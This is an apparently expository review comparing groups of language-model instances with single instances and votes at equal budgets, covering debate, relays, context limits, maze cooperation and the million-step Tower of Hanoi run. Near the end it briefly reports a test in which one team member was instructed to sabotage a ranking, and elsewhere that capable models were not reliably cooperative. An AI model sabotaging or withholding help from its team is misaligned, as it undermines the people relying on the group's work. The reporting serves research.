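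Without an outside check, a critic from the same model has to find the errors itself, and it may have the writer's blind spots. In Anchan and Sen's model, a critic that catches a share $q$ of errors, but shares the cause of the error with probability $\rho$, effectively catches only

$$q\,(1-\rho).$$

If 20% of drafts contain an error and a critic that fails independently of the drafter catches 70% of errors, 6% of drafts remain wrong after review. If half of the errors have a cause that also makes the critic miss them, 13% remain wrong.

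Different models may share fewer errors than copies of a single model, which can differ only through their prompts, random draws, or a deliberate choice of starting answers. Zhu and colleagues draw more answers than they need and begin the debate with the most varied set. This makes a right answer more likely to be present, but it requires extra samples and discards information. If six of ten answers agree, a vote can use that agreement, but a set of five chosen for variety mostly hides it, so the debaters have to recognise the right answer on its merits.

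### Long contexts and lossy notes

A model's accuracy can fall as its context fills up, even if the context still contains everything it needs. Tran and Kiela account for this by replacing the full context $C$ with a degraded version $\tilde C$, which represents what the instance can effectively use. The data-processing inequality still guarantees that $C$ is at least as informative as the messages, but not that $\tilde C$ is. If the degradation is bad enough, a group of instances that pass short messages may do better than one instance with a crowded context window.

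Anchan and Sen calculate when this happens. They call the extra failures caused by a crowded context the *attention tax*, and those caused by what a note leaves out the *handoff tax*. They measure losses as

$$g=-\ln(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failing at a step. Adding up $g$ over all the steps gives the negative logarithm of the chance that every step succeeds, if the steps fail independently.

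Their running example is a ledger with one transaction per step. The loss at a step rises with the number of tokens in the context at a rate $\lambda$, each transaction adds $k$ tokens, a note takes up $s$ tokens, and each handoff costs $h$. A single instance pays an attention tax that grows with every transaction, while a relay that starts a fresh copy for each transaction pays $h$ each time. Over $L$ transactions, the relay's advantage is

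$$(L-1)\left(\tfrac12\lambda kL-\lambda s-h\right).$$

With $\lambda=5\times10^{-6}$, $k=400$, $s=300$ and $h=0.02$, the relay does better than a single instance on ledgers of 22 or more transactions. If $\lambda$ is zero, the single instance does better at any length, because each handoff then loses something without any benefit. Tran and Kiela's main theorem describes this case. Handing off after every transaction is also too frequent. For long ledgers, the best number of transactions per copy is roughly $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, or about 4.5 in the example.

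Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on real ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to keep a running balance. Some transactions cancelled an earlier deposit or released a hold and gave only its number, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in a note. In the single conversation, the share of failed steps rose from 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they let a copy process twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh copy that started from a note. After correcting for context length, they estimated a tax of 0.036 per handoff, which lowers the chance of success by about 3.5%.

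They calculated from these two measurements that a relay switching to a fresh copy every five transactions should overtake the single conversation at 10 transactions. They ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three longer lengths. The table gives the share of ledgers with every transaction and every handed-over balance correct. It leaves out percentage fees, which were wrong whenever the balance was already wrong.

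| Transactions | One conversation, predicted | One conversation, observed | Relay, predicted | Relay, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The relay won at every length, and the model's predictions were within nine percentage points of the results. The relay also won when judged only by the final balance, by 64% to 49% at 20 transactions and by 10% to 0% at 100. The crossover remains untested, since the uncertainty range for its predicted value is 6 to 27 transactions and no run had fewer than 20. The estimate of the handoff tax is uncertain enough that the tax could be zero. Anchan and Sen settled their method of analysis after all the runs were complete, so the figures are not strictly a forecast.

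This relay, like the one that passed on a lemma, didn't need a second copy, because one instance with notes could have made exactly the same calls. Anchan and Sen make the same point about tasks with several independent branches, where they attribute a group's advantage to context management.

The attention tax also varies a great deal between tasks. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems. The same model's rate of wrong calculations rose only from 5.5% at the shortest length to 6% at the longest. But in a quarter of its replies at the longest length, the model left out the answer line the prompt required, usually after getting the number right. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this with less compute than a fresh copy would.

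How much is lost when one copy hands work to another depends on whether a note can contain everything the next copy needs. Copies can pass on a puzzle with almost no loss if its whole position fits in a few lines, and one system completed a million-step puzzle this way.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some problems require a long chain of steps, each using the result of the one before. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do much work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this limit by circuit depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Writing out the reasoning removes the limit, because later tokens can build on earlier ones. The theory is a rough guide in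 practice. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), one formal version of the limit takes effect only with prompts far longer than any computer could process.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove that one long chain of reasoning can outperform a huge number of short ones. In their simplest case, a graph consists of two separate paths of $L$ edges each. The model gets the edges in random order, with a starting point and two possible end points, and must find which end point is connected to the start. They assume that each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point. Then $L-1$ steps always suffice, while a model that takes at most $(L-2)/2$ steps is right exactly half the time.

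If a path has 1,000 edges and each copy can follow only 100 of them from the start, no copy gets near either possible end point, so a vote among a million copies is no better than a coin toss. Ten copies working in turn can solve the problem if each follows 100 edges and passes on the name of the point it has reached, which is all the next copy needs.

A harder version offers a choice between a short and a long route at each of $d$ forks. A short attempt then has a small chance of getting through, so a vote over many short attempts could in principle succeed, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$. With 100 forks, a model with a budget of 1.2 times the shortest route is right at most 55% of the time, and one with twice that budget can be right at least 86% of the time. Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a version for transformers, the design behind today's language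 models, but the proof relies on an unproved assumption in complexity theory. Trained models show the same pattern on these graphs in their experiments.

One instance could follow the whole path by thinking ten times as long, so a relay helps only when a single instance can't continue because it has reached its output limit or filled its context window. Thinking longer also stops helping at some point. Suppose an instance fails 16% of the time, and would still fail 8% of the time with unlimited thought. In one of Anchan and Sen's models, where copies either all fail together or fail independently, the failure rate of a large vote approaches 16% times the correlation between the copies. The vote beats unlimited thinking if that correlation is below about one half.

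Continuing from another copy's work can also narrow the search too early. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares independent attempts at competition mathematics and programming problems with attempts made after reading earlier solutions. The independent attempts did better, and a considerable part of the gap seems to arise because models explore less after reading earlier solutions. A finished but wrong solution can lead the next copy to repeat the same approach. Sharing only the name of a point on a path, or a lemma that a checker has accepted, saves the next copy work without tying it to the rest of the attempt.

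## What comparisons at equal budgets have found

Messages between copies can correct mistakes or spread them, and theory alone can't show which happens more often. Many experiments can't either, because they compare a whole group with one quick answer from one copy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used the results tables of nine studies to compare their groups with stronger baselines.

### Wins that a vote can match

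Five of the nine studies score a model working without messages in two ways, on a single answer written by taking the top token at every step and on an answer drawn from several samples, typically by a vote. They allow 318 comparisons of a group with both scores. The group didn't beat the single answer in 195 of them. It beat the single answer in the other 123, but in 53 of these it did no better than the sampled answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that about 15 of those 53 wins over the single answer were too large to attribute to chance, and the rest may not have been real.

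Choi and colleagues report that a vote over the debaters' opening answers scored 0.747, while the debate itself scored 0.715. This comparison is particularly clean because the debate used the same opening answers plus another round of computation.

In the eight studies with a sampled baseline or a matched budget, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and scored no higher in 74% of comparisons. In the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, groups scored 2 points higher, but that figure comes from plots of accuracy against cost, not from runs with matched budgets.

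These averages don't show how often groups help in general because, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns, the nine studies are not a random sample of the literature. Six are sceptical audits, and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 group configurations. The choice of studies can change the sign of a result. A method from Ke and colleagues beat their baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but came out 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

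Some groups lose to a vote because they do little besides voting. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design groups automatically with a vote among five samples, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Half of the 14 final designs from AFlow, which searches for the best arrangement of model calls, simply ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, the copies all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. Giving the copies specialist roles didn't help either. A team of specialists scored 53.4%, and a team of plain assistants scored 54.4%. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which groups running GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5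 Pro made significant gains.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested whether the content of the messages matters. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. In a placebo version, each copy read messages about unrelated questions, which a program had cut or repeated to the same length. The real debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. With 250 questions, gaps this small could be chance, but the experiment makes it unlikely that debate beats voting by more than about 3.5 points. Synthesis from several drafts did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens.

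### One agent that thinks for as long as the group

A group also has to beat a single copy that thinks for longer. Tran and Kiela compared the two with the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning and which exclude the prompt and final answer. Their questions require several facts in a row, as would a question asking for the birthplace of the architect of the tallest building in a certain country's capital. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) at six limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

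The single agent had the highest average score at every token limit from 500 upwards. At 1,000 tokens it was right 41.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a debate, 37.9% for a relay of copies, and 33.3% for a judge choosing among several independent answers. The judge did worst because dividing a small budget leaves each attempt too short to make progress. At 10,000 tokens the debate and the judge nearly caught up, both scoring 42.0% against the single agent's 42.6%, while the relay scored 38.7%.

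At 100 tokens, groups clearly beat the single agent, with debate scoring 37.0% against 29.0%. That lead is weak evidence about cooperation, since 100 tokens leave hardly any room for reasoning. The limit also worked badly for the Gemini models, where Tran and Kiela found that a group making several calls got more visible reasoning out of the same nominal limit than a single call did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, was an exception to the overall pattern on MuSiQue, the harder set of questions. Debate beat the single agent there at every limit from 500 tokens up, scoring 47.0% to the single agent's 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. But the single agent seems to have stopped early. When it was prompted to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering, its score at 5,000 tokens rose to 45.5%.

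The relay and the single agent made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions both ways with 1,000 tokens. Both methods got 265 right, only the single agent got another 124, and only the relay got another 72. The relay considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the relay had the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply. Always choosing the right answer when either method found it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, so the two methods complement each other if a good selector is available.

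Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts this relay as one long thread, not a group. Excluding it, Tran and Kiela's groups score 0.2 points higher than the single agent on average instead of 0.7 points lower. "About equal" is therefore a fairer summary of their results than "worse", although the single agent usually used fewer tokens.

Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that a group should do better when one copy can't make good use of its context. They tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with a blank symbol, the single agent still did better. At 50% the two were about level, and at 70% the relay won. The reversal was clearer when they used random words instead of the blank symbol. When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic,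 it led at every number they tried.

Tran and Kiela conclude that a relay helps most when relevant material is hard to tell from misleading material, and that length alone is not the problem. The experiment tests the mechanism more than it guides practice, because few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random. A relay also does better in a more ordinary case, long working contexts such as the ledgers with many transactions that Anchan and Sen tested.

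### Work that comes apart

The structure of the task matters more than these question-answering tests suggest. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and changed only the model and the arrangement of agents. They ran 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent; several agents working separately, with a program joining their reports end to end; a coordinator that hands out work and checks it; a discussion among equals; and a mixture of the last two.

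The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives detailed scores, which the table shows as percentages for three of the arrangements.

| Type of task | One agent | Separate agents, reports joined | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
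| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |

Agents discussing as equals scored slightly higher than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, groups scored almost the same as a single agent because large gains and losses cancelled out.

In the financial tasks, a single agent looked at merger news, then at company filings, and ran out of steps before it got far into either. A group could send one agent to the news and regulators, another to the filings and a third to the effects on the business, and a coordinator then combined their findings. Agents that exchanged no messages got about 70% of the gain that groups with a coordinator got, so most of the benefit came from dividing up the search, which is closer to the aggregative route than to synergy.

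The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to happen in order. To make a diorite wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. A group with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents was pointless, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory.

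Groups and single agents had the same limit on total iterations, but single agents took 7.2 turns on average and groups with a coordinator took 27.7. The groups' losses are convincing because they did worse despite taking more turns. Their gain in financial analysis is less certain because the single agent had iterations left, and Kim and colleagues included no arrangement that used that spare budget for several complete attempts and then picked one.

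The score of the single agent was the most reliable predictor of whether a group would help. In the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, the effect of adding agents, with the other terms held fixed, is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

where $z$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at $z = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that line, more agents are unlikely to help. When they checked the line on software repair and command-line tasks, it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing an arrangement and not a universal law.

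The figure of 45% is best treated as approximate. The estimated coefficient is 0.040, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would put the line anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Each score in the check also comes from only 20 tasks, so luck alone can easily move it by 11 points. When a single agent scores high by luck, the group compared with it looks worse, which would produce some of the pattern even if adding agents had no effect. The rule also works mainly in one direction, since groups gained little or nothing on web research and command-line tasks, which were both below the line.

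Jwalapuram and colleagues found an exception to this rule. They wrote 588 test problems that should suit a group. Each problem gives a month of share prices for several companies, along with several investors' purchases and sales. The model has to work out on which days each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, and then who got there first or last. A vote among five GPT-5 samples solved 57.0% of the problems, well above Kim and colleagues' threshold. A hand-designed system solved 96.5% at a similar cost to the vote.

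In the hand-designed system, one model call turns the problem into a structured list of investors and conditions. For each investor, a Python program then uses one call to extract the relevant prices and another to do the calculation. The program compares the results and names the winner. No call has to read all the prices and keep track of every investor at the same time.

This is the largest positive result in these comparisons, but it isn't clean evidence that interaction helps. The vote had no Python program to organise the work or make the final comparison, so the two sides had different tools. The investors' cases are also independent until the last step, so one copy could go through them in turn with an empty context window for each. The result does show that a good division of the work can improve results far more than extra samples. The automatic systems mostly failed to find such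 a division. Their largest significant gain with GPT-5 on these problems was 6 points, at 1.9 times the cost.

The hand-designed system also needed a model that could do each part of the task. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's score only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and it didn't help GPT-4o, because that model kept misreading prices and getting sums wrong. Kim and colleagues found that groups stop helping when one agent already does the whole task well. Together, these findings suggest that a group is most useful when the model does each part reliably but can't yet manage the whole task.

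### When no copy has all the evidence

Splitting evidence between copies gives them information to exchange, but they may communicate it poorly. For example, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave Llama 3.1 8B a hidden-profile task, in which the facts that every copy sees point to a wrong candidate.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |
| Vote among 5 copies with partial evidence | 3,965 | 7.7% |
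| Vote among 30 copies with partial evidence | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate among 5 copies | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages about unrelated problems | 34,819 | 24.8% |
| Guessing among the four candidates | 0 | 25.0% |

The vote gets worse as it gets larger because most copies choose the wrong candidate, and adding votes makes that candidate more likely to win. Debate beats a vote with almost the same number of tokens by 17 points, but it does worse than random guessing. Since guessing requires no communication, the best result that copies can get without communicating is at least 25%, and the coordination effect is negative.

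The placebo did better than the real debate because messages about other problems moved many copies off the wrong candidate, leaving their answers about as good as guesses. In a few runs, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B faced a different obstacle. It solved all 50 problems when it had the full evidence and none when the evidence was split, and 94% of its text was private thinking that the other copies couldn't read.

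Copies that exchange information can still misunderstand one another. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had to agree on every move and could talk however they liked. Their score was the share of the shortest route they completed, so a pair that stopped two squares short on an eight-square route scored 0.75.

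To separate cooperation from maze-solving, Davidson and colleagues also gave the same mazes to single copies. Half of the models solved nearly all of them from a complete map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-hidden maps. When two copies of the same model held one half-hidden map each, virtually every model did worse than it had alone. Performance fell most for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

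A small difference in notation made one conversation between two copies of Grok 3 fail. The first copy gave positions as row then column, without saying so, and the second put the column first. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so these coordinates didn't reveal the mismatch, and the copies disagreed about where the walls were.

The single copy saw both maps, so it had the same evidence as the pair. The pair may not have had the same number of tokens, though Davidson and colleagues think that limits on context and turns are unlikely to explain the drop. They partly remedied the drop by having a stronger model take the first few turns before handing over to a weaker one. The weaker model then did much better, apparently because the opening turns had settled how to describe the maze.

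Groups of agents can fail because of poor cooperation as well as misunderstanding. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a simulated workplace in which agents take turns, are instructed to help one another, and lose nothing by doing so. Across eight widely used models, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative. A model can evidently fail a group task that it has the skill to do, so a low group score doesn't always indicate a lack of ability.

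Pairs of agents also struggle with programming. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. Cursor avoided this problem in its large coding projects by having worker agents finish separate tasks without talking to each other.

### Teams with one strong member

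So far the members of each group have mostly been copies of one model. When a group contains different models, its best member working alone becomes a strong baseline for the group to beat. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then take a majority vote. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the members were o4-mini (78% right alone), Claude Opus 4 (76%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (61.5%) and GPT-4o (53.5%). The table gives results for this and four other tests, each with 100 questions.

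| Test | Average member | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best member | Discussion with a hint | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 77.3 | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6 | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 | 79.0 |

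Pappu and colleagues define strong synergy as matching or beating the best member, but on these tests they measure the shortfall from coverage (the last column), which gives shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1%. The teams without a hint scored within two points of the best single member on four of the five tests, a gap too small to distinguish with 100 questions. They fell far behind only on MATH-500.

The researchers gave the team a hint naming which member to trust on each question. They used the answer key to pick a member who had answered correctly, whenever there was one. With the hint, the team scored 83% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 78% for its best member, but a user could not give this hint without already knowing the answers. Copying the named member every time would have scored 88.8%, so the team lost almost 6 points by departing from the hint during discussion.

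Discussion without a hint beat a plain vote on all five tests. The gap was widest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 answered 29% of the questions correctly and the other three members 12.5% to 15%. The vote, which gave all four models equal weight, scored 14%. The team scored 28% after discussion, so the others must often have adopted GPT-5's answers. But the simplest way to get that score is to run GPT-5 alone. The budgets weren't equal either. The vote took four model calls and the discussion about 24, most of which also included the conversation so far as input.

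Pappu and colleagues investigated the cause of the losses using two older, smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, a team of four imagines a crash landing on the Moon and ranks 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One member received NASA's explanations for the right ranking. That member's error was 14.8 when it answered alone (lower is better), but the team's error was 25.4 even when it knew who the expert was. When all four members had the explanations, the team's error was 16.2, about the same as a single expert's, so discussion was not harmful in itself. The three uninformed members tended to propose a compromise between their rankings and the expert's, and teams that compromised more did worse. Teams of eight did worse than teams of four.

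Some of these teams consisted of four copies of one model, so the problem doesn't depend on mixing models. It can arise whenever one copy has read something that the others haven't. The same habit of averaging advice protected the teams when one member had instructions to sabotage the ranking. Their results were barely worse, because averaging diluted the bad advice just as it diluted good advice.

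### Old models and newer ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the weakest models produced some of the worst failures. Llama 3.1 8B was used in the hidden-profile debates, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini compromised with the Moon expert. Better models may well stop leaving out private clues or confusing rows with columns. In the maze test, larger models and those that reason before answering already tended to do better in pairs, with some exceptions.

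Other findings depend less on the model. A vote over the opening answers will always take less compute than the debate that follows them, and making a wall in three steps will never need three agents. Tran and Kiela also repeated their comparison across several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking. Both methods improved with newer models, and the single agent still did as well as the relay or slightly better.

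Kim and colleagues' rule depends on scores, not particular models, so a user can apply it to a new model by measuring how well one agent does. A better model scores above the threshold on familiar tasks, where a second agent is probably a waste, and brings harder tasks within reach. Zhou tested Claude Opus 5 on one such harder task, proving research-level theorems. The model proved 40% of them in its ordinary coding scaffold, just below the threshold, and 71% with a coordinator and several provers. The rule would predict an improvement, though extra computation may explain part of it.

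## Whether interaction gives a collective a new capability

Few groups beat non-communicating instances on an equal budget, but some probably do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 474 comparisons of a group with a vote or a baseline, both under the same limit on some resource. The group trailed by more than luck would easily explain in 171 comparisons and led by that much in 35. Luck alone would produce about 12 such leads.

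To conclude that a winning group has a new capability, we need four premises.

1. The group reliably does the task.
2. No single instance does it reliably, and neither do non-communicating instances with the same budget.
3. The group's success depends on how its members pass their outputs to one another.
4. Whatever meets these conditions has a capability that belongs to the organised group and not to its parts.

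Suppose a proof needs three hard lemmas. An instance that spends a whole session searching for one of them finds it 30% of the time, and a checker confirms it. The deadline leaves time for two consecutive sessions. A lone thread can find at most one lemma before it has to start writing, so separate threads always fail, however many there are. A group can put ten instances on each lemma in the first session, and it finds all three with probability $(1-0.7^{10})^3$, or about 0.92. In the second session, one more instance receives the lemmas in a few lines and writes the proof correctly 90% of the time, so the group succeeds 83% of the time.

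This example meets the first three premises, so any dispute about it concerns the fourth.

### One instance in every role

Since the members share their weights, one instance could play every role in turn. Without the deadline, a single thread could search for up to thirty sessions, record each lemma that the checker accepts, and then write the proof. It would succeed about 90% of the time, more often than the group, because it can move on to the next lemma as soon as it finds the current one. So the capability may already have been in the weights.

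Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* that a single model instance can reproduce certain multi-agent workflows. In these workflows, a rule picks an agent at each step, and the model receives that agent's instructions and the text so far. A single instance with the same weights, given the same instructions and text in the same order, computes the same probabilities, so the full record of the run has the same distribution. The theorem assumes that tools behave predictably, that the choice of the next agent depends only on the text and the tools' results, and that both runs always take the top token or share their random draws. The last condition is stricter than necessary, because fresh draws from the same probabilities would also give the same distribution.

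Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on six sets of programming, mathematics and reading questions. The model ran automatically designed workflows in two ways, first with a separate call for each agent and then in one conversation where it switched roles. Workflows from the design system AFlow averaged 78.9 with separate calls and 77.7 in one conversation. Workflows from Xu and colleagues' own system averaged about 79 both ways.

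The experiment differs from the exact replay that the theorem describes, because in one conversation each role can read everything that came before. This sometimes helps. For example, the small model Qwen-3 8B solved 90.5% of the HumanEval programming problems in one conversation and 86.8% with separate calls.

Having one instance read everything can also hurt, because a long job fills its context window. Some theorems against delegation ignore this limit. Ao and colleagues prove that no network of delegates can beat a central decision maker with the same information, but Anchan and Sen point out that the proof gives the central decision maker unlimited capacity. However, a single instance can keep notes and clear its window, so a finite context explains why work needs to be divided but not why it needs more than one worker.

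Private evidence can sometimes give a collective a capability that one instance lacks. Suppose two hospitals hold records that bear on the same diagnosis. If the only rule is that no context may contain both sets, one instance can do the job alone by reading the first set, writing an anonymous summary, clearing its context and reading the second. If the records can't leave each hospital's computers, the job needs an instance at each hospital. Together, the two instances can then do something that neither can do alone from its own location, though the obstacle is where the files are, not a lack of skill.

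Time limits work in a similar way. The lone thread in the lemma example needs at least four sessions, and about eleven on average, but the deadline allows two. The group's advantage over the thread is real, and it is the same kind that copies have when they divide up separate pieces of work.

The simulation objection shows that the job doesn't need several instances, but not that it needs no organisation. Even without a deadline, the lone instance has to search for the lemmas separately, send them to the checker, keep notes and clear its window at the right moments, and it fails if it skips the notes. Similarly, a processor can run a chess program one instruction at a time, but that doesn't mean the chip could play chess without the program.

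The source of the organisation therefore matters. If a program outside the model determines which role comes next and what goes into the notes, part of the ability lies in that program. If an instance given only the exercise splits up the search and keeps notes on its own, there is little reason to credit anything but the weights.

### Who designed the group

A group of model instances can have a capability even if the credit for it belongs to the scaffold or to the people who usually write the roles and message routes. In the same way, an aircraft can fly even though its engineers deserve the credit for making it.

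The objection is more serious when the design contains part of the answer. A hand-designed system far outscored a vote among GPT-5 samples on the share-price problems, but people had already worked out how to break up that kind of problem. By contrast, an instruction to read other copies' answers and think again contains nothing about how to solve any particular question. An evaluator can run the same design on unrelated tasks to estimate how much of a solution the designers supplied.

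Groups that organise themselves answer the objection more directly. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising a group of agents for tasks such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A language model scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. In the best arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, and each read all its predecessors' finished work before choosing a role or sitting the task out. With sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this scored 0.875, 14% more than the 0.767 scored when one agent assigned the roles.

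Eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.724 when they worked in a fixed order, but 0.503 when they all chose their roles at the same moment with only a history of roles from earlier tasks to guide them. Dochkina attributes the difference to copies taking the same role because none could see what the others were doing.

Weaker models also benefited less from choosing their own roles. In another comparison, doing so raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered the open model GLM-5's score from 0.574 to 0.519.

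These results weaken the design objection, because a capable model can invent its own division of labour, although people still set the order in which the agents worked. But they strengthen the simulation objection, because copies that act one at a time, each reading everything before it, do what one instance would do if it wrote all the contributions itself and changed roles between them. The results also don't show that any of these groups beats a single instance, because they only compare groups with each other.

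### Training one model on the group's answers

Another way to challenge the claim that a group has a new capability is to move its skill into one model through *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of another system, in this case the group. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, had three language models answer questions together, trained each of them on the joint answers, and then had the improved models work together again, for up to three rounds. Over 15 tests, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%.

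Successfully training a single model to do what a group did, known as distillation, refutes the claim that only a group could ever have the capability. It leaves open whether the group had the capability first, because training changes the model's weights. Some setting of the weights in a large model would do almost any task, so showing that a model could learn a task is much weaker evidence than showing that it could already do it.

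The detailed results suggest that models learn only part of what a group can do by imitating it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, three general-purpose models scored 60.4% by debating. After one version of the training, the models averaged 35.9% individually and scored 65.3% as a group. Each answer was limited to 512 tokens, so the group may have scored higher partly because it had more room to reason.

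On the MATH problems, the same debate scored 74.6%, below the best member's 81.7%. After training, the best member's score rose to 84.3%, still above the group's 80.1%. A model can evidently improve after training on the answers of a group that scored lower than it did. One likely reason is that a third of the training data in this version came from the strongest single model and another third from each model's own answers.

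The 8.0% is therefore a poor measure of what copies of one model could gain by exchanging messages. The members were different models or differently trained versions of one model, and some of the methods involved no messages. One routed each question to a single model, and another merged the models' weights.

A cleaner experiment would train two identical copies of a model, one on answers a group reached through discussion and the other on answers that a vote or a checker picked from independent samples, with the same budget for both. If the two copies improved equally, the discussion would have added no training benefit beyond that of selection.

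### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time until the whole stack is on the third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

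Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call started with an empty context window and made one move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The call returned a move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the calls for the next move.

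At least three calls attempted each move. The program counted identical answers and kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers with formatting errors. It also threw out answers longer than 750 tokens, because very long answers were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

If each call is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability

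$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

The run is perfect only if this happens at all 1,048,575 moves. The table shows the chance of that when $p = 0.999$.

| Version | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| One call per move, no vote | about $10^{-456}$ |
| One call per move, vote among any practical number of complete runs | effectively zero |
| Vote at every move, lead of two | 35% |
| Vote at every move, lead of three | 99.9% |

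The votes are selection, because the calls for a move don't read one another's answers and the program returns one answer unchanged. Passing on the position is a handoff, and it works unusually well because twenty numbers in three lists contain everything the next call needs. Without the votes, the handoffs would pass on the first mistake, which would come after about a thousand moves. The handoffs allow voting on each move, rather than only among complete runs that all contained errors.

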